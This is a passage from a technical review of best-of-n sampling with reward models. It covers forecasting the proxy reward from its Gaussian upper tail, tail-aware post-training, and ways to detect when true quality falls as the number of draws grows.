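| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Choosing the most familiar response regardless of reward (last row) did almost as well as the penalty on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. This suggests that the reward model was harmful on those tasks, and that similarity to the generator's usual answers was a better guide to correctness. The result may not carry over to a stronger reward model. Huang and colleagues' clearest decline also came from OASST, so much of this evidence concerns a single weak model.

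The choice of features to predict also mattered. With features from a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never rose above 74.9%.

Each of the three rules picks the highest-scoring of 512 draws, using a fixed score, so the usual formula puts its reference drift at about 5.2 nats, or less where outputs repeat. On BigBench-Hard, the rules' accuracy at that drift ranged from 1.7% to 22.1%.

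### Forecasting the proxy reward from a pilot

When n is large, the average proxy reward of best-of-n depends almost entirely on the upper tail of the reward distribution. Li, Qian and Mou (*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, 2026) use this to forecast the average reward of a large search from a small sample. They assume that the top share α of rewards for a prompt follows a Gaussian curve, while the rest can have any shape. In their experiments α is 20%, but they fit the curve only to the highest 10% of the sample, to be safe.

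A Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ has, in its top tenth,

mean = μ + 1.755·σ

standard deviation = 0.411·σ

The method measures the mean and standard deviation of the top tenth of pilot scores and uses them to solve for the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. It then forecasts μ + σ·E(n), where E(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. For n = 1,000, the forecast is the mean of the top tenth plus about 3.6 times the standard deviation of the top tenth.

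Suppose the top ten of 100 pilot images have an average aesthetic score of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The forecast for best-of-1,000 is 6.7. If the standard deviation were 0.25, the forecast would be 6.9. A standard deviation estimated from ten values can easily be off by 0.05, so a pilot of 100 gives a useful but rough forecast.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most a constant times √(log n / m) for n draws and a pilot of m outputs, plus a term that vanishes quickly as n grows. If the assumption holds, forecasting for a million draws instead of a thousand raises this bound by only 41%. Halving the bound requires a pilot four times as large.

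The evidence for the Gaussian tail comes from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model working on problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. For two partial answers, the researchers sampled 5,000 completions each and compared the sorted rewards with those expected from a Gaussian. The R² was 0.996 and 0.999 in the top fifth of rewards, and 0.985 and 0.971 over all rewards. Nine other cases looked similar. This test is easy to pass, because two sorted lists always rise together. Kwa and colleagues also found roughly Gaussian rewards in most of their tests of text models, which makes the assumption more plausible for text. Neither set of tests covers image rewards.

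The main experiments test the forecasts indirectly, by using them to guide a search. The search generates several 100-token openings, samples a few dozen completions of each, forecasts the best reward each opening could reach, and spends the remaining budget on the most promising one. With 500 samples per problem, this gave a total reward of 91.2 over the 30 AIME problems, compared with 61.5 when the search chose openings by their average reward. The tail therefore added useful information beyond the average. The guided search also beat best-of-n throughout, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper reports two totals, 247.1 and 337.9, for what appears to be the same best-of-1,000 run.

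The forecast can fail if the reward doesn't have a Gaussian tail. A reward with a maximum can't keep rising as such a tail predicts, and a detector that only passes or fails each picture has no such tail. A small pilot may also miss a rare kind of output. If one picture in 10,000 is a glitch with an aesthetic score near 10, a pilot of 100 pictures has a 1% chance of including one, but best-of-10,000 would return one in most runs.

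### Training for a larger search

*What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026), by the same researchers, uses tail forecasts to train a generator. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward of a single response. If users will run best-of-n, the upper tail matters more, but sampling hundreds of responses per prompt during training takes a lot of compute. The paper's method, Tail-Extrapolated Advantage, samples 16 to 64 responses and estimates how each one affects the forecast for best-of-128. It gives extra weight only to responses in the top quarter, and this weight grows faster than the reward.

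The main test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on varied instructions. On 250 new prompts, the new method's average best-of-256 reward was 14.75, compared with 13.27 for GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. With 16 samples per prompt in training, the new method still scored higher at best-of-512, by 15.19 to 14.32.

The average reward of a single response also rose, from −1.13 to 0.58. Normalised GRPO reached 0.45 for a single response and 14.21 for best-of-256, the latter about half a point below the new method. A separate language model judged the selected answers and preferred those from the new method in 54% to 64% of comparisons. The 54% was against normalised GRPO (136 wins out of 250) and could be due to chance.

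Forecasting too far ahead made the training less effective. With 64 samples per prompt, aiming at best-of-128 raised the best-of-512 reward by 1.52 over GRPO, while aiming at best-of-512 itself raised it by only 0.46. Li and colleagues attribute this to the limited sample. A more distant target gives more weight to the spread of the tail, which is the hardest part to estimate.

This method changes the generator's weights, so the log n formula would measure drift only from the newly trained model. Any drift during training would be additional.

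### Why true quality needs its own measurements

Both papers forecast the proxy reward. With a Gaussian tail, the forecast rises with every extra draw, even when the returned outputs are getting worse. In their first paper, Li and colleagues leave the errors of imperfect reward models to future work.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* tries to forecast the turning point without any correctness labels. It fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the reward scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It then puts the fitted means and spreads into its formula for the turning point, and stops the search early if the wrong answers' scores have the wider spread. However, the method only assumes that the higher-scoring group is correct. If the reward model prefers a common mistake to the right answer, the method will treat the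 mistakes as correct, and the error can't be detected from the scores alone.

When labels are available, the forecast can use the rank curve, which plots the average true reward at each proxy rank. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the curve of true quality against the number of draws, n, never has more turning points than the rank curve. If the rank curve has a single peak, a search can safely stop at the first n where an extra draw no longer helps.

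Even with labels, however, best-of-n results can't be extrapolated to arbitrarily large n. Outputs in the top share δ of the ranking can change the average true reward of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1−δ)ⁿ of the reward's range. For the top 0.1%, that is 10% of the range at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. A fault confined to those outputs could therefore be almost undetectable in a test of best-of-100 but largely determine the result of best-of-1,000. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool is enough to guarantee that a rising curve will keep rising once n exceeds the pool's size.

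In their simulations, true quality was still rising at n = 512 when the proxy's errors came from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom), although their theory proves that it must eventually return to the average of an ordinary output. With a heavier tail (2.5 degrees of freedom), the decline was already visible by n = 512.

In real data, such declines were uncommon. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given the question, none of the accuracy curves showed a statistically significant decline. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at n = 256. Among the 1% of answers Tulu scored highest, accuracy dropped from 5 points above the average to 3 points below it.

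This resembles the aesthetic predictor, which also scores outputs without seeing the prompt, but missing information wasn't enough on its own to cause the decline. Tulu showed no significant decline when a placeholder replaced the question, and none of the models showed one on GSM8K, with or without the question. The unfamiliar input format may also have contributed to the decline.

Gui and colleagues also tested a rule for capping n, using public data with 32 responses per prompt and 65 combinations of task and reward model. The rule uses half of the data to check whether the four highest-ranked responses are worse than average. If they are, it picks a cap from that half and tests it on the other. The highest-ranked responses were rarely worse than average, and only in code generation. The check was about as good as the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy, a simpler measure, at identifying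 where a cap would help. With only 32 responses per prompt, the check can't rule out a decline at larger n.

The same check would work for prompt drift if each label recorded whether an output did what the prompt asked. In a pool of 1,000 images ranked by reward, best-of-100 would return one of the top 30 over 95% of the time, so someone could estimate how often its outputs violate a given prompt by labelling only those 30. For best-of-1,000, the pool would have to be several times larger.

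These checks should also cover each kind of prompt separately, because an average can hide a decline like the one Gao, Rezaei and colleagues found on prompts that specify a number of objects.
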